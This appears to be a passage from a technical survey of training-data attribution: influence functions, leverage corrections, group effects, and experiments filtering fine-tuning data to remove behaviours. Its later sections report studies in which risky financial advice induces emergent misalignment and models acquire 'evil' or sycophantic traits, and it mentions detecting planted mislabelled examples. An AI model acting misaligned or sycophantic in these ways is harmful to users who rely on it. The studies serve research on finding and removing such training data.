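1. Take 1,024 training sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and choose 50 of them at random before computing any scores.
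2. For each of 50 seeds, train one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each lack one of the chosen sequences. This makes 2,550 runs.
3. Within each seed, give every run the same starting parameters and the same batches. The missing sequence leaves its batch of eight with seven.
4. For each of 487 held-out blocks of text, average the change in loss over the 50 seeds.
5. Compute Spearman's coefficient between the scores and the measured effects of the 50 removals, then average over the blocks.

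The average correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, the older method it builds on, so both rankings had a real but moderate relation to the effects of retraining. The 95% intervals, about 0.012 either side, come from resampling the blocks of text and leave out uncertainty from the choice of 50 sequences and the seeds. Any remaining noise in the measured effects would keep even a perfect method's correlation below 1. The test was easier than most applications in one respect, because each sequence made up about a thousandth of the training data. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million training examples, where the effect of a single example is likely to be much harder to detect.

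Li and colleagues point out that a model trained on less data also gets fewer updates if the number of passes through the data stays fixed. After a large removal, comparing this model with one trained on everything therefore mixes the effect of the missing content with the effect of shorter training. A fairer comparison is with a model trained after removing the same number of other examples.

### Attribution for a single training run

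An engineer can make the variance term in the error formula zero by fixing the seed and the order of the data instead of averaging over seeds. The goal is then to work out how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, does this by computing the exact derivative of the finished model's output with respect to the weight of every training example. It works backwards from the finished model through the training updates, adding up each example's contribution at every update.

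Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with everything else fixed. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model of about two billion parameters. The best existing method reached about 0.25 on the classifier, and no existing method did better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses accurately, while predictions from TRAK, an influence method that randomly compresses gradients, and from EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

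The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which Ilyas and Engstrom describe as predicting an average over runs rather than the result of one run. But the result shows that a linear prediction can be almost perfect for small random removals, so poor approximation of the derivative is a large part of the problem elsewhere. Accuracy falls for larger removals because the model's response is no longer close to linear.

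MAGIC is best suited to questions about a few outputs, because each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard procedures don't. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and measure only the effect of data used after that, but this leaves out the effect of the earliest data. An engineer who plans to retrain with a new seed needs the average effect across seeds, and must repeat the calculation for several seeds to get it.

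The measured accuracy of an attribution method can depend heavily on whether it accounts for the optimiser used in training. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that follow a recorded training run. It measures an example's reference effect by skipping the example in a single update and then replaying the rest of the run. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's update. For GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between estimated and reference effects from 0.43 to 0.83 at one learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update.

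The learning rate itself made an even larger difference. With the corrected method, the correlation for a small image classifier was 0.09 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.79 at 0.00001. A method that looks nearly useless in one training set-up can therefore look good in another. Rounding errors and the slight unpredictability of graphics processors accounted for relatively little of the error.

### Planting facts in the training data

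Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model on information it could not have learned elsewhere. For the Controlled Attribution Benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on documents about invented facts. One kind of fact is that a made-up function always returns a certain made-up value. Another is a rule for sending objects to one of two queues. The researchers then asked about each fact in wording that none of its documents used, and measured recall, the fraction of the fact's $N$ documents that appeared among the $N$ highest-scoring ones.

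TRAK's recall on 50 function facts fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A random ranking would score 0.02. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25, a standard keyword search, did well throughout, largely because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the right documents.

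Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to dilution. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a document's score is usually the average of its tokens' scores. Suppose 5 of a document's 200 tokens state the fact and score 1 each, while the others have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those 5 tokens add only 0.025 to the average, while the others add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

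The usual training loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct next token probability $p$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. Yu and colleagues replace it, when computing scores, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

When a model has learned to predict a fact's key token with probability 0.99, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on that token is a hundredth the size of the gradient of its log-odds. A token that the model still predicts poorly, such as an arbitrary item name, keeps most of its gradient. Using log-odds instead of cross-entropy restores the weight of the well-predicted tokens, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document removes much of the noise.

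In one test with 50 documents per fact and the irrelevant documents included, a method that compares gradients without curvature correction had a recall of 0.01. Keeping the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Like other retrieval checks, however, recall does not measure causal effects. Removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact may change almost nothing, yet the benchmark counts all 50 as correct answers. Some of the decline could also come from how often the model saw each document. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50.

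They therefore also tested the new loss by retraining on FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing dataset. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight seeds, and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found documents the model depended on more. When they removed the most documents, changing the loss increased the fall for TRAK from 8% to 40%, a factor of 4.9. Changing the loss and keeping only the top ten tokens increased the fall for EK-FAC from 30% to 46%. Most of this increase came from the loss, since keeping only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six points in either direction.

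Ranking documents by the log-odds score identified better ones to remove, even though the model was trained with cross-entropy and the score is therefore further from the true derivative of the training loss. A plausible reason is that a well-learned document has little effect on the finished model but had a large effect earlier in training, when the model was learning the fact from it. Deleting the document removes that earlier effect too.

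### Using small models to predict large ones

Thousands of retraining runs are feasible for a small model but not for a large one, so researchers often measure effects on a small proxy and assume they also hold for the large model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten datasets, such as books, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and measured the loss on six test sets. They then checked whether datasets that raised or lowered a small model's loss did the same for the largest model.

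A 57-million-parameter proxy, trained with 175 times less computation than the largest model, predicted most of the variation in that model's loss. The share of variation explained ($R^2$) was 0.97 or higher on four of the six test sets, 0.89 on the Pile, a broad collection of text, and 0.65 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Proxies could be useful even when their own answers were no better than guesses. The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation, were less reliable on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

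Attribution scores also carried over between image classifiers of different sizes. On the ImageNet dataset, scores from a proxy 1,000 times smaller than the target model had a linear datamodeling score of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the target itself. The proxy's scores were therefore almost as accurate as the target's, but both had low accuracy.

These results support using proxies to compare whole sources of training data. They are weaker evidence about single documents, because switching from books to scientific papers changes a model far more than deleting one page does. A high $R^2$ also doesn't mean that effects are the same size in both models, so an engineer who needs to predict how far a behaviour will fall still has to calibrate the proxy against some runs of the larger model. The largest language model in the study had only 760 million parameters, and the tests covered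 ordinary language tasks, so it is unclear whether the documents that cause a harmful trait in a small model also cause it in a much larger one.

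## Predicting the effect of removing many training examples at once

Engineers who filter a training set usually remove hundreds or thousands of documents at once, so they need to know the group effect, which is the change in the model's behaviour from removing all those documents and retraining. Retraining for every candidate set would take far too long, so they usually add up the scores of the individual examples instead. This works only if the effect of a group equals the sum of its members' individual effects, an assumption called additivity.

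Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the shortcut on logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Logistic regression retrains quickly and has a single best solution, so random seeds add no noise. They used five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For most datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each holding between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They tried to make the shortcut fail by grouping related examples, such as those that share a feature value or strongly influence the same test example. Then they removed each group, retrained, and compared the actual effect with the sum of the influence scores.

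The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were surprisingly high, between 0.89 and 0.99. But the predicted effects were consistently too small, often by a lot, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. The pattern also held for naturally occurring groups. When each group was one crowdworker's contributions to a language dataset, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86. Some of the agreement may come from group size, because the constructed groups varied a hundredfold in size and larger groups tend to have larger effects.

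These scores could be used to find which of several data sources matters most, but not to predict how far a behaviour will fall. Koh and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which the sums had little relation to the effects, or even the opposite sign, so they had no general explanation for why the two were so closely related in real data.

### Leverage

The influence formula uses the curvature of the loss over the full training set. Removing examples also removes their contribution to that curvature, and with less curvature the model's parameters change more than the formula predicts. The Newton step, an older approximation, recalculates the curvature without the removed group. Koh and colleagues found that it was close to the true effect in most of their tests, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group.

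Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply this correction to each example separately and then add up the results. For linear and logistic regression, it amounts to one division:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{influence score}}{1-h}.$$

Here $h$ is the example's leverage, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the example influences the model's prediction for that same example. In linear regression, $h = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$, where $x$ is the example's list of features and $X$ is the table of features for the whole training set. If an example has a leverage of 0.6 and its recorded answer rises by 1, the model's prediction for it rises by 0.6. The logistic version uses the curvature of the logistic loss and also multiplies by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability.

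An example with high leverage $h$ pulls the model towards itself, so the model's error on it is small. The influence score is proportional to that error. If the example were removed from the training set, the error would be larger by a factor of $1/(1-h)$, which the score leaves out.

In the earlier toy average of ten values, each value has a leverage of 0.1, so every score was a tenth too small and the order was still right. When leverages differ, the order can be wrong. Suppose one example has an influence score of 8 and a leverage of 0.1, and another has a score of 6 and a leverage of 0.5. Their true effects are 8/0.9 ≈ 8.9 and 6/0.5 = 12, so the example with the lower score has the larger effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that, even in linear regression, differences in leverage can cause influence functions to miss the single most influential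 example.

A small regression shows the same problem. Suppose we fit a straight line by least squares to five points, at $x$ = 1 to 5, and get a flat line at a height of 10. We want to raise its prediction at $x = 3$ by removing points.

| Point | Value | Leverage | Influence score for removal | True effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 9 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| $x = 2$ | 9 | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.29 |
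| $x = 3$ | 11 | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| $x = 4$ | 15 | 0.3 | −1.00 | −1.43 |
| $x = 5$ | 6 | 0.6 | +0.80 | +2.00 |

The points at 1 and 2 have the same influence score, but removing the one at the edge has nearly twice the effect. In linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, which is 2 for a straight line. The average leverage is therefore the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, it is 0.001, and the correction hardly matters. With 5,000 parameters, it is 0.5, and a typical score is about half the true effect.

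Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regression, using three image datasets, an email dataset and a dataset of recorded sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, sometimes at random and sometimes in coherent groups. The corrected sums were close to the true effects in nearly every case, while the uncorrected sums were usually too small. On a set of film reviews, the uncorrected scores were accurate when examples far outnumbered parameters and became less accurate as the training set shrank.

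This explains much of what Koh and colleagues saw. If most examples have similar leverage, all the sums are too small by about the same factor, so the groups stay in the right order. But in the experiment on telling cats from dogs, the uncorrected sums underestimated the effects of groups chosen in different ways to different degrees, which put the groups in the wrong order. The corrected sums were still accurate, so a better score was enough to fix that failure.

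High leverage can also make bad data harder to find. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set of a classifier for cars and trucks. Uncorrected scores tended to understate how much removing this copy would change the prediction for the test image, so someone using them to look for planted examples could underrate the harmful one.

All of these tests used logistic regression, and the corrected sums were still somewhat off for the recorded sounds. The correction requires the inverse of the curvature matrix, which can only be approximated for a large language model. It also treats examples one at a time, and the proof that the corrected sums stay close to the Newton step assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated ways, which is not true of near-copies.

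### When a perfect ranking chooses the wrong group

Hu and colleagues isolated the error caused by interactions between examples by studying linear regression, where the exact effect of removing each example is easy to calculate. This let them rank examples perfectly by individual effect and take the top $k$. They prove that this method can still choose the wrong group, and give two reasons, amplification and cancellation.

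Amplification means that a group has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects. The clearest case is a set of $c$ identical copies of one example, each with leverage $h$:

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}, \qquad ch < 1.$$

For two copies with a leverage of 0.4 each, the ratio is 2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 6. Removing one copy changes little because the other still constrains the same part of the model, but removing both leaves little data that does. As $ch$ approaches 1, the remaining data barely constrain that part of the model, and the ratio grows without limit. With a leverage of 0.01, removing two copies has 2.02 times the effect of removing one, so adding up their individual effects estimates the combined effect well.

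Suppose a dataset contains two copies of example A, each with an individual effect of 5 and a leverage of 0.05, and two copies of example B, each with an effect of 3 and a leverage of 0.4. An engineer who can remove two examples and follows a perfect ranking of individual effects will remove both copies of A, for a total effect of 10.6. Removing both copies of B would have an effect of 18.

Cancellation occurs when removing a group of examples has a smaller effect than removing only some of them. In the five-point regression, the exact effects of removing each point individually rank the point at 5 first (+2.00) and the point at 1 second (+0.50). Removing both raises the prediction by only 1.67, less than removing the point at 5 alone. With all five points in the fit, the point at 1 lies below the line and pulls it down. Removing the point at 5 tilts the line enough that the point at 1 lies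 above it and pulls it up, so also removing the point at 1 lowers the prediction.

Removing the points at 1 and 2 raises the prediction by 3.17, more than removing any other pair. Their individual effects are only 0.50 and 0.29, but removing both leaves no points on that side to keep the fitted line low. Removing the top two points in a perfect ranking of individual effects raises the prediction by about half as much.

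Whether examples interact in this way depends on their cross-leverage, which measures how far the prediction for one example moves when the recorded answer for another changes. If every cross-leverage is zero, picking the top $k$ examples by exact individual effect gives the best group. Hu and colleagues show that a single non-zero cross-leverage can be enough to make this method fail. They prove this by constructing labels and test points that produce the failure, which shows that it can happen but not how often. The high correlations that Koh and colleagues measured suggest that sums of scores often put real groups in roughly the right order, at least for simple models.

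### Recalculating after each removal

Adaptive greedy selection reduces the problem by updating the ranking as it goes:

1. Train the model on the current data and estimate the effect of removing each remaining example.
2. Remove the example with the largest effect.
3. Retrain, and estimate all the effects again.
4. Repeat until $k$ examples are gone or no removal would help.

In the five-point regression, this method also starts by removing the point at 5. By the new estimates, removing the point at 1 would then lower the prediction by 0.33, while removing the point at 3 would raise it by 0.43, although it would have lowered the prediction at the start. The adaptive method therefore removes the point at 3 next, for a total change of +2.43 instead of +1.67. It still misses the best pair, the points at 1 and 2, because neither looks best at the first step and the method never puts a removed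 point back.

Hu and colleagues prove that the same strengths and weaknesses hold more generally. In their cancellation setting, the adaptive method finds the best pair if that pair contains the most influential example. In their amplification setting, it fails because it starts with an example outside the best group.

Adaptive selection produced a larger average effect than taking the top $k$ at every group size in each of three experiments: linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on waveforms, and a small neural network on handwritten digits. In an artificial dataset with two clusters of 50 examples on opposite sides of the true values, the two methods did about equally well up to 50 removals. After that, the adaptive method was clearly better because it accounted for the removal of one whole cluster.

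The drawback is that this requires a lot of retraining. Without shortcuts, a single evaluation for the digit network would have taken around 10,000 training runs. For a language model, an engineer might at most remove documents in a few large batches and recompute the scores after each batch, which would account for some interactions between batches but none within them.

### The case against additive tests

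Hu and colleagues also object to judging attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score, because that metric adds up the scores of individual training examples. A method might do well on it because it is better at attribution, or only because it fits the additive assumption better.

The test may also be a poor guide to filtering because the random halves of the data it removes seldom include every document that teaches a given fact. If ten documents teach the same fact, all ten will be missing from about one random subset in a thousand. A filter aimed at that fact would try to remove all ten, a case the test almost never includes.

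Additive predictions sometimes work despite this objection. The linear datamodels described earlier, for example, predicted the effects of small, deliberately chosen removals well. Researchers can also easily change the test to allow any way of predicting a whole group's effect, and to use groups of similar examples instead of random ones.

Additivity remains popular because it makes the search for a group trivial, and Rubinstein and Hopkins list it as a desirable property for that reason. *STRIDE* (2026) explicitly assumes additivity, and also assumes that only a few training examples matter for any given output. These two assumptions make it possible to work out scores for many examples from far fewer measured groups.

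Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that picking the top-ranked examples counts near-duplicates several times over. They instead score a whole group by how much more uncertain a prediction would become without it. This favours varied groups, but finding the best one is again a hard search. Picking examples one at a time is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible score only for a simpler quantity, which is how much a group would reduce uncertainty if it were the only training data. This quantity does not measure the effect of removing the group from a large dataset.

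### Curvature in the target

Every failure in the five-point example comes from how the parameters respond to missing data, because the target (the line's prediction at one point) is linear in the parameters. Many other targets are not. Test loss, for instance, usually falls quickly at first as the model improves and then levels off.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this second kind of curvature. Let $u_i$ be the gradient of training example $i$ multiplied by the inverse curvature of the training loss. To a first approximation, removing the example moves the parameters by $u_i/N$, where $N$ is the size of the training set. For a target $f$, the estimated effect of removing a group $S$ is

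$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S} \nabla f^{\top}u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} u_i^{\top}\mathbf{H}_f\,u_j,$$

where $\mathbf{H}_f$ is the table of second derivatives of the target. The left-hand sum is the usual total of influence scores. The right-hand sum adds a term for each pair of examples. If the target curves upwards, this term is positive for two examples that push the model in similar directions and negative for two that push it in opposite directions. In logistic regression, similar examples with the same label usually get a positive term and similar examples with different labels a negative one.

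The pairwise term and the leverage correction address different errors. For a linear target, the pairwise term vanishes because $\mathbf{H}_f$ is zero, so it cannot explain why two copies have six times the effect of one. The leverage correction adjusts how far the parameters move but does not account for curvature in the target.

A model with one parameter illustrates the effect of curvature in the target. Suppose the test loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 10)^2$, the trained model has $\theta = 6$, and each of several similar, helpful examples moves $\theta$ by 1 towards 10.

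| Change to the data | Sum of first-order estimates | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Add one example | −4 | −3.5 |
| Add two | −8 | −6 |
| Add four | −16 | −8 |
| Remove one | +4 | +4.5 |
| Remove two | +8 | +10 |

Adding redundant helpful data therefore does less good than the sum predicts, and removing it does more harm. The way the parameters respond adds to this asymmetry. In linear regression, the size of the effect of removing $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$ is its influence score times $c/(1-ch)$, while for adding $c$ further copies the factor is $c/(1+ch)$. With $h = 0.4$ and $c = 2$, these factors are 10 and about 1.1. Koh and colleagues likewise note that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group but overestimate the effect of adding one.

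The two kinds of curvature have opposite effects when an engineer removes harmful examples to lower a loss. The parameters move further than predicted, which makes the true improvement larger than the estimate, but the loss levels off, which makes the improvement smaller. This probably explains the exception Koh and colleagues found, since it concerned removals that lowered the test loss. The engineer therefore can't assume that the summed scores underestimate the benefit.

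Heo and colleagues tested their estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a nine-layer image network. For each combination, they built 50 groups of similar examples, usually 400 per group, and retrained the model without each group in turn. The rank correlation between summed influence scores and true effects ranged from strong, on handwritten digits, to almost zero. Adding the pairwise term raised this correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. An older correction, which instead expands the parameters' response to second order, was unstable and sometimes made the estimates worse.

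The correlations for simple sums are much lower here than in 2019. All the groups within each test were the same size, so differences in size could not raise the correlations, and most of the models were neural networks. Heo and colleagues did not check whether the individual scores were in the right order, so this may not be a case of a correct ranking failing. But both predictions used the same individual estimates, so the improvement must come from the added term.

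### Choosing data to add

The same estimate can guide the choice of new training data. Heo and colleagues pick examples one at a time, always taking the candidate with the best influence score after subtracting a penalty for overlap with the examples already chosen.

They first tried this on small networks that classify images of digits and clothing. They used each method to choose a subset from a pool of 5,000 images, then trained a new network on that subset alone. Choosing the images with the highest individual influence scores gave worse results than choosing at random. When the subsets were small, nearly all the chosen digits came from a few classes, and a network cannot learn to recognise a digit that is missing from its training data. With the overlap penalty, the subsets were as varied as random ones and produced better networks.

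They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions and answers. They made a separate selection for each of seven tasks, covering mathematics, common sense, science and reading. Random selection scored 63.0 on average. Selection by individual influence averaged 57.3 and did worse than random on six of the seven tasks, though two of those gaps were small. Adding the overlap penalty raised the average to 66.9. With the penalty, selection by influence beat random selection on every task and was the best method tested on five of them.

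The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Random selection scored 46.8%, individual influence 19.4%, and influence with the penalty 52.7%. Methods that selected examples only by their text similarity to the target task scored highest, at about 58%. Heo and colleagues suggest that these methods did better because the problems are so alike that the model needs near-identical examples.

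The penalty added less than a tenth of a GPU-hour per task to the about 31 GPU-hours that the rest of the procedure took. Without the comparison to random selection, somebody using the individual scores would have had no sign that they were making the model worse.

### Interactions among more than two examples

Even a pairwise correction can miss redundancy. Suppose a model can answer a question as long as at least one of ten documents about it remains in the training data. Removing any one or two of them has no effect, so perfect measurements of individual and pairwise effects would all be zero, even though removing all ten would change the answer.

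Heidari and colleagues try to capture such patterns by learning directly from retrained models. Their method replaces the single weighted sum of a linear datamodel with combinations of products. If $z_j$ is 1 when document $j$ is in the training data and 0 when it isn't, the ten-document case is $1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)\cdots(1-z_{10})$. Expanding this into separate interactions would give over a thousand terms, but the product form is short enough to learn from relatively few training runs.

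They tested this on an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups of training data. Some groups taught the same step and could replace each other, while others taught different steps that the model needed together. The best version, fitted to results from 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible combinations, had 89% lower squared error on new combinations than a linear datamodel. The advantage was smaller for a language model fine-tuned on facts, where the share of variation explained rose from 0.58 to 0.67.

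The artificial task was designed to contain strong interactions, so the smaller gain is probably a better guide to ordinary data. The method also requires hundreds of training runs, and in the artificial task it worked with 24 groups, not thousands of separate documents. An engineer would have to group the documents beforehand, and a bad grouping could split ten copies of the same fact across ten groups.

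## Filtering training data to remove a behaviour

Engineers who filter training data usually take the simple approach: they score each document separately and delete the ones at the top of the list. A full test of whether this removes a behaviour has five steps:

1. Define the behaviour and a way to measure it, such as 100 test questions and a rubric that another language model applies to the answers.
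2. Give every training document an attribution score for that behaviour.
3. Remove the documents with the highest scores, for example the top 10%.
4. Retrain from the same starting model with the same settings.
5. Remove the same number of documents at random from the original data, retrain again, and compare the two models.

Step 5 is the matched random baseline, which removes the same amount of data at random to control for the shorter training that comes with a smaller dataset. If a filter cuts harmful answers from 20% to 14% and random removal does the same, the attribution scores contributed nothing to the reduction.

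### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, published a test in which this procedure mostly failed. They used OLMo 3 7B, a language model whose developers publish its training data. The developers trained it on general text, then on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning (a stage called mid-training), and finally fine-tuned it on examples of an assistant answering questions.

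To make repeated retraining affordable, Rosser and Lee replaced the fine-tuning stage with a smaller version. They took about 25,000 documents, 1% of the fine-tuning data, and trained a rank-64 adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They then chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning than before it:

- using bold type and other formatting
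- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored every document for each behaviour with several methods. One was EK-FAC, and another was a probe, a linear classifier they trained to recognise the behaviour in a model's activations. An activation method compared the shift that fine-tuning caused in the model's activations on a document with the shift it caused on questions that bring out the behaviour. A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much each document might encourage the behaviour.

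Filtering worked only for refusal. For the other behaviours, removing the top 10% of documents generally worked no better than removing a random 10%, whichever method was used to choose them, and removing 25% still left most of the behaviour in place. Filtering with the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that retrained model also scored like the model before fine-tuning on all the other behaviours, so the fine-tuning had probably gone badly. For both-sides answers, Rosser and Lee also tried removing more and more of the documents that the judge ranked highest, but the behaviour declined no faster than with random removal.

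The phrase "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising case. Only about 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Each 10% filter removed 2,500 documents, yet the retrained models used the phrase as much as before. Rosser and Lee do not report how many of the 50 each filter removed, so a poor ranking could be part of the explanation.

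Two of their other tests did not depend on a ranking. In one, they deleted every bold marker from the training data, but the share of answers with bold type did not fall. In the other, they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Six of the seven behaviours still appeared, although bold type and validating feelings were weaker. The seventh, refusal, did not increase. When they added back the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, the coding model started refusing again.

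Nobody measured the true ranking for any of these seven behaviours, so the experiment is not an example of a correct ranking that failed. But the coding test suggests that a better ranking would not have helped much with most of them, because they appeared even without any of the other kinds of document.

### Behaviours the model already had

Rosser and Lee think most of these behaviours were already present after mid-training, as parts of an assistant persona, a character the model can adopt. On this view, fine-tuning mainly makes the model adopt the persona more consistently, and almost any examples of an assistant at work will do that. The mid-training data also included Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that the developers reused in fine-tuning.

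Their evidence comes from the model before fine-tuning, which gave a usable answer to only 14.5% of the test questions, compared with 49% for their fine-tuned model and 98% for the published one. Much of the apparent difference in behaviour could therefore come from the earlier model going off topic. To test this, they started its replies with "Okay," which is how its reasoning often begins. For some behaviours, this closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model. Gaps remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that coding data had produced less strongly.

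They also took answers from the published model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the earlier model continue them. It showed most of the behaviours by itself. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught.

This explanation fits refusal well, since refusal was newly taught and filtering could remove it. It doesn't explain why filtering failed to remove validating feelings, which also seems to have been newly taught. The filters may have missed the relevant documents, or the model may have learned the habit from the sympathetic tone of many documents that never use the phrase.

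### A control experiment with a known cause

A filter can also fail because the scoring methods don't work. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest, retrained the model, and had GPT-4o grade 100 answers to each of eight questions.

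The last column below shows the percentage by which each method reduced misalignment compared with random removal. For EK-FAC, this is (13.94 − 12.15) / 13.94, or 13%.

| Method | Harmful documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% | – |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% | 0% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% | 13% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.14% | 56% |
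| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% | 81% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% | 100% |
| True labels | 100% | 0.00% | 100% |

Filtering with EK-FAC cut the misalignment rate by 35%, while random removal cut it by 26% and left the mix of harmful and ordinary documents almost unchanged. With about 800 answers per model, this difference is roughly one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Without the random baseline, EK-FAC would have looked fairly useful.

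EK-FAC removed 191 more harmful documents than the activation method but left about twice as much misalignment. The difference in misalignment is about four standard errors, too large to come from the sampling of answers alone. However, the table gives only one result per method, and a different training seed might have changed the difference. A likely explanation is that some harmful documents contribute much more to misalignment than others, and the activation method removed more of those. Paulo and colleagues found that documents varied in this way within a dataset containing only bad advice.

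The control shows that the judge and the probe can find openly harmful documents when these make up half of the data. It is weaker evidence that they can find whatever makes a model present both sides of an argument. The control also compares the scores with labels, so it doesn't test whether any method ranked the documents by their causal effects.

### Filters that worked

Other researchers have reduced unwanted behaviours by filtering, mostly in datasets where they had planted the harmful examples. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or mistakes in school mathematics. The researchers wanted to find which examples made the models "evil" or sycophantic.

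An ordinary influence function takes its target gradient from particular answers, so it can favour training examples that merely share words with those answers. Concept Influence replaces this with the gradient of $v^{\top}a$, where $a$ is the model's activation and $v$ is a direction that represents the trait. Kowal and colleagues also derive two cheaper scores by dropping parts of the formula:

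$$\text{vector filter} = v^{\top}a(x,y), \qquad \text{projection difference} = v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt in a training example, $y$ is the answer in the training data, and $y'$ is the answer the model already gives. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training on an example that matches what the model already does changes it little. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference, and almost 20 minutes with either kind of influence function.

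Removing the highest-scoring examples generally reduced the trait substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like the evil answers in the test. Training only on the top-ranked examples strengthened the trait. Kowal and colleagues got an evil score of about 1 out of 100 from the full insecure-code dataset and about 10 from a small subset with high influence.

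These filters worked even though the rankings behind them differed. The correlations between scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions were mostly only 0.37 to 0.45. Two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.45 can't both have a correlation above 0.85 with the true effects, so at least one method produced a useful filter from a clearly imperfect ranking. When half of the data is harmful, a filter can misorder many examples and still remove mostly harmful ones.

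Kowal and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant conversations, which were written by volunteers and contain no planted examples. About 2–3% of them are toxic. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. The evil score rose with the amount of data, so it may be lower here partly because the model was trained on less data. The right comparison is therefore with a random 5%.

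For this test they chose Qwen2 over the newer Qwen2.5, because Qwen2.5 was already good at following instructions before fine-tuning, probably because of mid-training. They wanted to avoid a model that had already learned what they were trying to teach it, a problem Rosser and Lee think they had in their own work.

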